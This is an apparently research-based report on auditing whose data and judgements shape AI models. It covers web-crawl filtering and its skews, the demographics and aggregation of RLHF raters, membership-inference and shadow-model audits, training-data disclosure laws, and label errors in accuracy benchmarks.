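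| Language | World's speakers | Common Crawl pages | Hugging Face data, by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5% | 42.1% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 14.3% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Spanish | 6.8% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Arabic | 4.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| German | 1.6% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Japanese | 1.5% | 5.6% | 3.1% |

The last column counts only single-language datasets, and multilingual ones make up another 35%. German has about 20 times as many crawled pages per speaker as Arabic. The figures don't show how much of this gap is due to the crawler and how much to what people write online.

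Developers can also let website users choose the pages. For GPT-2 (2019), OpenAI took pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) notes that 71% of Reddit's users in 2016 were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29. In a public replica of GPT-2's training data, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents.

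Next, software identifies the language of each page. Even accurate software can produce a bad corpus for a rare language. Suppose 100 pages in a million are in that language, and the software recognises 99% of them but also assigns 0.1% of all other pages to it. The corpus will then contain 99 correct pages and about 1,000 wrong ones.

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) found problems of this kind in many corpora. For the study, 51 volunteers checked up to 100 lines from each of 205 corpora, each covering one language in one of five public datasets.

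| Dataset | Languages checked | Correct lines, all languages counting equally | Correct lines, weighted by language size | Languages with under half correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |

Each sentence in the first three datasets comes with a translation, which also had to be correct. Fifteen corpora had no correct lines. The volunteers focused on the smallest languages and didn't speak all of them, so the figures are rough. Still, a buyer who saw only OSCAR's 99% wouldn't know that 11 of its languages were mostly unusable.

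Language identification also removes English written in places where most people speak another language. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, automatically extracted the creators' locations and occupations, and ran ten filters on a page from each site. The language filter CLD2 removed pages associated with Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages included a translation or mixed two languages, while others were in English but full of local names. Asian pages scored lowest on all four language filters even after the researchers controlled for topic and length. All the pages had already passed one English test, so the full loss is probably larger.

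Quality filters come next. For GPT-3 (2020), OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages from random crawled pages, and favoured pages that resembled the first group. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Other things being equal, a school in an entirely rural county would score 6.9 percentage points lower than one in an entirely urban county, and doubling local home values would add 1 point. These effects are modest, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

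The scores had little to do with quality in the usual senses. Unreliable news sites scored about as well as reliable ones. Scores for English-language exam essays varied far more with the question than with the examiners' marks. Pulitzer-winning plays and poetry scored below fan fiction.

Lucy and colleagues' results suggest that such filters select mainly by topic. Using a version of the GPT-3 filter to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages eliminated 33% of home inspectors' pages, while keeping only the top tenth retained 38% of news correspondents' pages. Individuals' pages did better than organisations' under nearly every filter, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations' writing is more polished.

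Many developers also use a blocklist. C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from the April 2019 crawl, excludes any page containing a word from a list originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined this filter by comparing versions of C4 with and without it.

| Version of C4 | Pages | Tokens |
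|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All cleaning except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| Final corpus | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist removed 8% of the remaining pages but 21% of the text, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word. Only 31% of the removed pages fell into groups with mostly sexual content. Others were about medicine, law or politics. In a small sample of removed pages that the researchers read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual.

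According to a dialect classifier, the blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of the final corpus. Without the blocklist, its share would have been about 0.11%, so its scarcity is mostly due to something else. People may rarely use the dialect on web pages, earlier filters may have removed it, or the classifier, which was trained on tweets, may fail to recognise it in longer texts. Dodge and colleagues did not study whose pages the other cleaning rules removed, although those rules discarded 64% of the English pages.

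They recommend against word blocklists. An alternative is to block known websites. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) uses a list of about 3.7 million adult web addresses, which schools use to control internet access. A clinic's page on sexual health would pass this filter, but if the list includes a whole social network, the filter excludes everyone who writes there.

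Deduplication, which removes repeated text, could help small groups by reducing a press release on 500 sites to one copy. It could also harm them if their few pages repeat the same prayers or public notices. Lucy and colleagues did not test this step, and they tested each filter separately, whereas developers apply several in a row.

Some people would rather keep their writing out of training data, as Lucy and colleagues point out, so removal is not always a loss to the author.

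### Surveys of public datasets

Dataset builders are easier to list than the people who write web pages. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced 3,916 public datasets of text, speech and video to their original sources. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) report in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* that organisations in North America and Europe made 93% of the text by volume, 61% of the speech and 60% of the video. Organisations in Africa and South America made less than 0.2% of each.

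The number of languages and countries represented has risen every year, but most of the new data still comes from the same places. Longpre and colleagues measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which would be 1 if a single country made everything. Across dataset makers' countries, the coefficient was 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video, with no significant change since 2013. Language concentration didn't fall either, except in text datasets when the researchers grouped languages into families.

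These figures reflect where the datasets' makers are headquartered, not who is in the data, so a collection of Hindi speech from a California university counts as American. The text datasets are for fine-tuning, the later stage of training on smaller, selected collections, and not the web text that developers use first, in pretraining. There are signs of change since the survey ended in 2024. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, multilingual datasets that include English accounted for 20% of Hugging Face downloads in November 2025, compared with 12% of all downloads to date.

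Tracing sources also showed how much information is lost when developers repackage data. Dataset licences barred commercial use for 21% of the text, but 99.8% of the text had at least one original source with some restriction on commercial use. YouTube, which forbids outsiders from crawling it, supplied 69% of the speech and 71% of the video.

Documentation can also be wrong about who wrote the text. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), an audit from August, found two resources whose descriptions implied that native speakers had written the text but whose methods sections contradicted this.

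Even when every document in a corpus is available, it is hard to tell which regions the text came from. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, the newest large audit, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used only web addresses to try to assign a country to each of the 30.9 billion documents in two open corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2. They found a country for 25.6% of the documents.

Many of those labels are doubtful. Al Ghussin and colleagues compared samples of them with the location of the website's server and the region declared in the page's code. Even their most confident labels matched the server's location 22% of the time and the declared region 41% of the time. The three can differ for good reasons, since an Egyptian recipe in Arabic might be hosted on a French server at a ".com" address. They therefore advise against reading the labels as the location of authors or readers.

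Reading the pages gives better results where authors describe themselves. Lucy and colleagues identified a country for 63% of the websites they studied and estimated that 91% of these labels were right. But most web pages don't belong to a site with an "about" page, and people who write one may differ from those who don't.

### Testing a closed model

When the corpus is secret, an outsider can still try to determine whether it included a particular text. This method, called membership inference, relies on the fact that a model usually predicts text from its training data better than other text. But some text is easy to predict even if the model never trained on it, so the auditor needs, for comparison, similar documents that the model certainly did not train on.

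Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, published a procedure for this in November:

1. Split each document into passages and calculate several measures of how well the model predicts each one.
2. Combine the measures into one score, with weights learned from documents whose membership the auditor knows.
3. Combine the passage scores in a way that gives extra influence to the most suspicious passages, since traces of training may appear in only part of a document.
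4. Compare the document's score with the scores of documents known not to be in the training data.

The last step gives a p-value:

p = (1 + number of known non-members scoring at least as high) / (number of known non-members + 1).

If one of 99 non-members scores at least as high as the suspect document, the p-value is 2/100, or 0.02. This is valid if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that a suspect document not used in training would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of non-members. The researchers tested the procedure on models whose training data they knew.

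| Training data | Stage | Ranking score (0.5 = guessing) | Members found with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Pretraining | 0.755 | 15.6% |
| Synthetic web-style text | Fine-tuning | 0.848 | 15.2% |
| Medical questions and answers | Fine-tuning | 0.970 | 53.5% |

The fine-tuned models had trained on each synthetic text ten times and on each medical record twice. Niu and colleagues suggest that text leaves weaker traces when a model trains on it less, which would make web-scale pretraining data the hardest to audit.

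Collections are easier to detect than single documents. When half the papers in a collection had been in the training data, a test of the whole collection detected this for about 75% of collections of 30 papers and for all collections of 100. But a list of individual papers flagged as training data, drawn up so that on average at most 10% would be flagged wrongly, included fewer than a tenth of the papers that the developers had used.

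A publisher may need only to prove that someone used its archive, but an auditor of representation needs to compare shares, such as the proportions of Nigerian and British newspaper articles that a developer used. In principle, the Rogan–Gladen correction could estimate these shares. Suppose the developer used half the articles in each group. If the test detects 15.6% of the used articles and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag 8.3% of all articles, and the correction will give (0.083 − 0.01)/(0.156 − 0.01) = 0.5. But if the test detects only 10% of the used Nigerian articles, it will flag 5.5% of all Nigerian articles, and the same correction will give 31%. The auditor would need to know the detection rate for each group, which requires articles from each that are known to have been used.

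The non-members must also resemble the target documents. Niu and colleagues suggest using texts that appeared after the model's release, but a model may predict these worse simply because they discuss new events. In the medical data, when only a tenth of the records were members, using mostly long answers for comparison pushed false accusations above the 10% limit. The auditor also needs the probability the model gives to each token of a chosen text, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide.

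Access to the model's internals allows other tests. In *idSCD*, Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) train a reference model on one dataset, record which keywords it associates with which labels, and check whether the audited model has similar associations. On average, their method beat the established ones they tried, but they tested it on text classifiers trained on small groups of datasets. Outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

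*Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2022) describes a way to test whether a training set had too few people from some group. The auditor trains "shadow" models on data with the right mix of groups, using the developer's training method. The auditor then uses a simple classifier to tell the audited model from a shadow model by how accurately each answers batches of questions. If the audited model's training data had too few women, its accuracy should differ from the shadow model's in opposite directions for men and women, so the classifier will do much better on one sex than the other. The auditor compares that gap with the gaps that arise by chance between models trained on the right mix.

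Juarez and colleagues tried this on models that predict Californians' incomes, where the right mix was half men and half women. They set the test's false alarm rate to 10%.

| Men in the training data | Skew detected by the shadow-model test | Skew detected from the accuracy gap alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 10% |
| 90% | 80% | 0% |
| 80% | 41% | 0% |
| 60% | 15% | 0% |

The simple method failed because most of these models were more accurate for women even when men dominated the training data. But for a model trained only on white people's faces, it detected the skew 99% of the time, compared with 64% for the shadow-model test.

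The shadow-model test could work for a model like the triage model if the health authority's auditor had suitable scans and knew how the developers had trained it. The test also works only if the model fits its training examples better than new ones, and it misses moderate skews. Outside auditors probably couldn't train shadow copies of a leading language model, because that would take a developer's budget and its unpublished methods.

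### What developers have to disclose

Since January 1, 2026, California's Training Data Transparency Act has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve categories, including how they acquired and cleaned the data and whether it contains private, copyrighted or synthetic material. The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content, which is a separate duty from Article 10's rules on representative data.

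Developers have disclosed little so far. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index found in December 2025, just before the California law took effect, that training data was among the subjects developers revealed least about. Orr describes the first disclosures under the new rules as broad and vague. OpenAI's disclosure lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from human labellers and users. Copyright holders can't tell from it whether their work is included, and nobody could use it to work out which populations the data serves badly.

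Dodge and colleagues' audit of C4 gives a good idea of what an auditor would need. They had the list of websites, the text, the filtering rules, and a version of the corpus from before each main stage of cleaning. From OpenAI's summary, an auditor could not tell whether a blocklist was used, let alone whose pages it removed.

Orr doubts that longer lists of contents would solve the problem. A list shows what a developer included but not why, and the reasons determine whose data gets in and what anyone could object to. Developers build datasets by trial and error, but later documentation presents the process as an orderly sequence, which hides the choices they made. Orr gives the example of the crawlers that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run. Outsiders don't know how these crawlers find pages or which pages they collect first.

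The C4 blocklist partly supports Orr. People who know it was originally made to clean up search suggestions can reasonably ask why it should be used to filter a language model's training data. But the stated reason for using it, to remove offensive text, didn't indicate that it would remove so much African American English. Dodge and colleagues found that by counting, so auditors need access to the contents of the data as well as the reasons for filtering it.

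Developers object that such details are trade secrets. xAI sued to block the California law, arguing that it violates the Fifth Amendment by exposing the company's secrets and the First by forcing it to speak. A federal court in California denied the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. The commercial worry is reasonable, because the choice of sources and filters affects a model's quality and a rival could copy those choices if they were disclosed in detail. Developers also have a less sympathetic reason for secrecy. Orr notes that copyright lawsuits give them an incentive to say little.

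Much of the information needed to audit representation would reveal little about how a developer builds its training data. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* recommends a standard table listing the size, origin and format of each language's data. A developer could add the share of text that each filter removed, by language, dialect and, where it can be estimated, region. It could show the source lists and exact filter settings only to an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement.

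## Whose judgements do labels and preference data record?

After training a language model on web text, developers pay people to judge its answers and train it further on those judgements. These raters are a second sample of people, usually far smaller than the group who wrote the text. On questions without an agreed answer, such as whether a joke is offensive, the finished model's answers depend on which raters the developer asked.

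### How ratings become a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two or more answers to a prompt and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the usual formula:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

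If 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting scores for the two differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A 90% majority would give a gap of 2.2, so the scores still reflect the size of the minority. But the developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Since A scores higher, a model that maximises the score gives A every time, not 70% of the time.

Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which softens this effect. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used a penalty weight of only 0.02 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). At that weight, full optimisation would in theory multiply the odds of A over B by e^(0.85/0.02), or more than 10^18, though real training presumably stops well short of that.

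Majority voting can remove a minority view earlier, when the labels are made. Suppose 30% of a population finds a certain kind of post harmful, and five people drawn at random vote on each post. The chance that at least three of them vote "harmful" is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163.

Of 1,000 such posts, about 832 get at least one "harmful" vote, but only 163 are labelled harmful. A detector that has to answer yes or no will learn to call nearly all of them harmless. With 15 raters per post, even fewer get the label, about 50. If the people who object are 30% of the population but only 10% of the raters, a vote among five raters labels fewer than 10 of the posts harmful.

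Majority voting discards the judgements of some groups more than others. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) found that agreement with the majority label can differ significantly between demographic groups. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most groups had identifiable rules for calling some items unsafe that the majority had called safe. Less is lost when the answer is obvious. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), majority labels captured opinion well on clearly sexist posts.

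### Who the raters are

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents on six families of language models for information about raters, and found most of it in the earliest papers. OpenAI used 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and 19 of them answered a survey about themselves. Of these 19, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or over, and nearly 90% had a degree. Anthropic's raters in 2022 all lived in the United States, and 68% were White. Later documents from both companies give no such figures.

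OpenAI also chose its contractors partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. This selects people by their judgements, so weighting the ratings by age or nationality could not correct for it.

Developers now get much of this feedback from AI models, and Meta wrote that models generated most of Llama 3's training data. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on labelling and describes a shift from people writing labels to people checking a model's suggestions. Checkers tend to accept plausible suggestions, so disagreement can disappear before anyone counts their votes.

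The effect of a rater's group is less clear. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of chatbot answers on gender-related topics from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. (The percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe odds, not points on the rating scale.) But agreement on toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a rater's group is a poor guide to that person's answer.

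*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that 550 raters choosing between two actions in everyday scenarios had similar overall tendencies across nationalities, ages and genders. Averages over many scenarios could still hide differences on particular ones.

Ali and colleagues also trained models on each group's ratings. Across seven models, training on women's ratings led to toxicity scores about 3.5 percentage points lower than training on men's. The effect is modest, but it shows that the choice of raters affects the model's behaviour.

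### Model opinions compared with surveys

The best-known early comparison is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023). They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared the probability each model assigned to each answer with how 60 groups of Americans had responded.

Their score for a question with N ordered answers is

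alignment = 1 − distance/(N − 1),

where the distance is the smallest total movement, in steps along the scale, that would turn one set of answers into the other. Suppose half of a group answers "a great deal" and half "not at all" on a four-step scale, while the model always answers "a great deal". Half the answers must move three steps, so the distance is 1.5 and the alignment is 0.5.

| Political views | OpenAI model without human feedback (davinci) | With human feedback (text-davinci-003) |
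|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The model trained with human feedback leaned towards liberals but matched every group less well than the model without it. It tended to give one answer with near certainty, for example more than 99% approval of Joe Biden, and no large group is that uniform. This is consistent with reward training favouring the most popular answer, although the two models may have differed in other ways. Santurkar and colleagues found that feedback moved models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. All nine models matched people over 65, Mormons and widowed people poorly.

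Elle repeated the comparison with seven open reward models and found that they instead best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. The models ranked the groups fairly similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Neither study traced its result to particular raters. Elle's result may partly reflect the method, since a reward model that spreads its scores evenly will appear closest to the group whose answers are most divided.

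### PRISM and later collections

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants talked with 21 language models, often about values or controversies, and rated the answers. The researchers matched their UK and US samples to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, and used quotas in 33 other countries to keep a few countries from dominating. The sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

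Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting some participants choose a model for everybody. They drew 100 Americans at random, picked the model those people rated highest, and checked how well it suited others. Drawing only men led to worse choices for the population. Drawing only White people led to slightly better choices for the population on average, so an auditor who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-White panel, even though its choices were worse for people who were not White.

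Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares it with PRISM and the data Anthropic released in 2022.

| | Anthropic | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters in subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473 (US, UK) | 2,215 (US, France, Brazil, India, Italy) |
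| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

With one rater per prompt, nobody can tell whether other people would have disagreed.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models offer raters too narrow a range of answers, a problem that better recruitment cannot fix. They showed answers reflecting different values to nationally representative samples in the same five countries, 15,000 people in all, and preferences varied widely in every country. But when 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preference scores. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four answers from a model included none that favoured tradition, or none that favoured security, so a rater who preferred such an answer could not choose one.

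Their remedy was to ask one model for four answers "that represent diverse values". The share of answer sets that included a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. Models trained on choices from these sets beat their original versions at expressing a chosen value about 70% to 90% of the time, compared with close to half the time for models trained on ordinary sets. GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from varied answers but not how human raters would respond to them.

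OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the public's preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several prompts, and a model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI made some changes to the Spec in response and rejected or postponed others.

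The 80% may overstate public support. The ranking model had already learned from human preference data, and OpenAI chose the prompts. Participants had to be able to read English, about a third lived in the United States, and OpenAI did not ask them about the final changes.

### Checking and correcting a pool of raters

Quotas and census matching are applied during recruitment, but employers can't always use them. OpenAI wrote that it could not legally hire InstructGPT contractors by demographic criteria, so it asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to identify.

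Keeping every rating is easier. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings, combined in five ways.

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use one rater | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting, but plain averaging did nearly as well. So the benefit seems to come from keeping the strength of people's objections, not from knowing who objected. The result for unanimous items may mostly reflect a lack of data, since raters disagreed on 85% of the answers.

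Developers can also reweight ratings by group, as pollsters do with survey answers. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this by copying ratings. Suppose a population is half type A, who rarely find posts offensive, and half type B, who often do, but six of nine raters are type A. The weights are 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 for A and 0.5/0.333 = 1.5 for B, a ratio of 1 to 2, so the developer duplicates each type B rating. If 30% of type A and 70% of type B find a post offensive, the expected share of ratings that call the post offensive rises from 43% to the correct 50%.

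In simulations with 3,000 tweets, this copying made a model's predicted share of people who would be offended about as accurate as training on a representative pool. It hardly changed F1, the score for yes/no answers, because few predictions crossed 50%. An auditor who checked only F1 would have missed the problem and the improvement. For hate speech, which was rarer, copying gave no clear benefit except on tweets that divided opinion. The simulation defined its two types of people by their views. Real demographic groups overlap much more in their views, so weighting by age or ethnicity would correct less.

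Raters may also make the same mistakes because they work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that shared conditions reduce the effective sample size. By the standard formula, if 40 raters' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their average is only as precise as that of about 8 independent raters (40/(1 + 39 × 0.1)).

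Some ratings may not record a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make up an answer on the spot, and that developers should test for this before deciding how to combine answers. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Repeating questions would help identify inconsistent raters, but removing them could skew the pool again if some groups are inconsistent more often, such as people working in a second language. Consistency checks also miss raters who reliably understand "helpful" differently, one as "informative" and another as "comforting".

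### Whose judgement should count

The argument for choosing raters who mirror the users is that the resulting model affects those users. PRISM's simulation supports this, since panels drawn from one group tended to choose models that suited people outside that group less well. A developer that does not ask the public still relies on somebody's values, usually those of its own staff.

Others would give expertise more weight. Judging whether a scan shows pneumonia takes medical training, and some questions about chatbots also have answers that most people don't know. On policy, OpenAI similarly argues that people who rank answers to particular prompts do not necessarily consider wider effects on society, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion. But experts' backgrounds can also affect their judgements. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compared ordinary raters of AI-generated images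 with raters trained in safety policy, and found that Black raters agreed more closely with the trained raters about bias. It did not record the trained raters' demographics, so it can't separate the effect of training from that of background.

A third group would give more say to the people a decision affects. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) points out that a majority vote often hides the opinion of the group a hateful statement targets. Members of that group may recognise a slur or veiled threat that everyone else misses, and they bear most of the harm if it stays up. If they make up 5% of a representative pool of raters, the others will outvote them whenever they alone object. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) describes a toxicity model that predicts each group's view separately, so that a moderator can put the targeted group's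 view first. But members of a group disagree with each other, and removing a post also affects the person who wrote it.

The most radical objection is that averaging people's judgements cannot settle a question of values. In PRISM, even the most popular model was Americans' first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it beside up to three others. Zhang and colleagues give the example of users who tell a chatbot about a loss. Some want an answer that draws on their faith, others want a secular one, and a compromise might please neither group. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) tries to make a model's answers vary as people's do, and other researchers would let each user choose.

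Those approaches suit advice and conversation, where different people can receive different answers, but they don't help a moderator who must remove a post or leave it up for everyone. Matching the population can also be the wrong goal, since some of the views a model could match are racist, as Santurkar and colleagues note. When one decision applies to everyone, someone has to choose whose judgement prevails, and a representative sample can show only how many people would disagree.

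## Are accuracy benchmarks correct and representative?

Even when a test question has a right answer, the benchmark's answer key can be wrong. A benchmark can also contain test items that appear in the training data, draw on narrow sources, or use scoring software that parses replies incorrectly. Faults like these carry over into any audit that uses the benchmark to measure a system's accuracy.

Label errors in a benchmark matter most for small groups. Suppose a triage model seems to misread 4 of the 80 test scans from people over 80. If 5% of those scans (also 4) are mislabeled, the labels could account for every apparent mistake.

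### How to find wrong labels

Checking every label by hand is slow, so researchers often have a model pick out the suspicious ones first. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this for ten popular datasets of images, text and sound, using a method called confident learning. For the triage model's 2,000 test scans, it would work like this:

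1. Get a prediction for each scan from a model that did not train on it. The auditor can split the scans into five parts, train on four, predict the fifth, and repeat until every scan has a prediction. Each prediction gives a probability for every label.
2. Use the predictions to estimate how often each true label goes with each recorded label. Suppose 8% of scans show pneumonia and have that label, 90% are clear and have that label, 1.5% show pneumonia but have the label "clear", and 0.5% are clear but have the label "pneumonia". Then about 2% of the labels, or 40, are wrong.
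3. For each scan, take the probability of the recorded label and subtract the highest probability of any other label. If a scan's label is "clear" but the model gives pneumonia a 95% chance, the result is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90.
4. Have people check the 40 scans with the lowest results.

Northcutt and colleagues showed each suspect item to five paid online workers and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. On average, only 51% of the suspect labels were wrong, so the human check is essential. The table gives five of the ten datasets.

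| Test set | Items | Suspect labels | Confirmed wrong | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 20,371 | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

The average label error rate across all ten benchmarks was at least 3.3%. This is a minimum because workers checked only the labels that the model had flagged. But some of these "errors" are ambiguous items. Most workers preferred the model's suggested label for only 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet errors. For the rest, both labels fitted, neither did, or the workers disagreed.

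MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in subjects such as law and high-school mathematics. Xiao and Cai (2026) report in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* that Gema and colleagues documented errors in the test in 2025 by manually reviewing questions, and then re-evaluated models.

### How a wrong key changes scores and rankings

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong for 50 of them. A system that answers every question correctly scores 95%. It can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key. In general,

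score = 0.95 × s + 0.05 × m,

where s is the share of the 950 sound questions that the system gets right, and m is the share of the other 50 on which it gives the key's wrong answer.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 950 sound questions | 940 | 925 |
| Right on the 50 questions with a wrong key | 48 | 20 |
| Same wrong answer as the key | 0 | 30 |
| True accuracy | 98.8% | 94.5% |
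| Benchmark score | 94.0% | 95.5% |

System B makes more than four times as many mistakes as System A but scores 1.5 points higher. This can happen if the errors in the answer key follow a pattern that B has learned, for instance because the same people labelled its training data. If the errors were random, neither system could learn them, and A would almost certainly score higher.

Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. But larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones. On ImageNet, the small ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the prevalence of mislabelled images rose by 6%.

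### The RVL-CDIP audit

RVL-CDIP is the standard test for software that sorts documents by type. It has 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letter, invoice and résumé, and the best published model scores 98.8%. In October, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reported a check of every page. The dataset's creators had never defined the categories, so the auditors wrote definitions. Seven undergraduate volunteers then spent about two years applying them, and the project lead reviewed every page they marked as wrong or unsure.

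About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Roughly half of the mislabeled pages fitted no category, and most of the others belonged in a different one. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, many of which were memos. These rates depend partly on the auditors' judgment, and they admit that letters and memos are often hard to tell apart. But if the true rate is close to 10%, a model can score 98.8% only by reproducing many of the errors.

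When Larson and Leach tried confident learning on the test pages with eleven models, it found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels, depending on the model. It found the fewest with the most accurate model. It estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of the labels were wrong, whereas the human review had found 11.8%, counting the pages left as unsure.

The method assumes that most labels are right and that errors stand out from them. In RVL-CDIP, the same mistakes recur throughout the training and test data, so a model learns to reproduce them. For example, the archive contains placeholder pages reading "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", most of them labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified every such test page as an advertisement. Because the predictions match the wrong label, comparing the two does not reveal the error.

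The same could happen if the triage model's labelling software always labelled "no change" as healthy. A model could learn to mark follow-up scans as clear when pneumonia lingers, and confident learning would not flag the errors. Northcutt and colleagues' estimate of 3.3% may therefore be far too low for datasets with consistent errors.

Correcting the labels in RVL-CDIP also reversed the ranking of two models. On the original labels, LayoutLMv3, a neural network that reads text, layout and image together, scored 94.8%, and a much simpler linear classifier scored 93.1%. On the corrected labels, LayoutLMv3 scored 94.6% and the linear classifier scored 94.8%. On the pages whose labels the auditors had changed, LayoutLMv3 gave the old label 76% of the time and the corrected one 16%.

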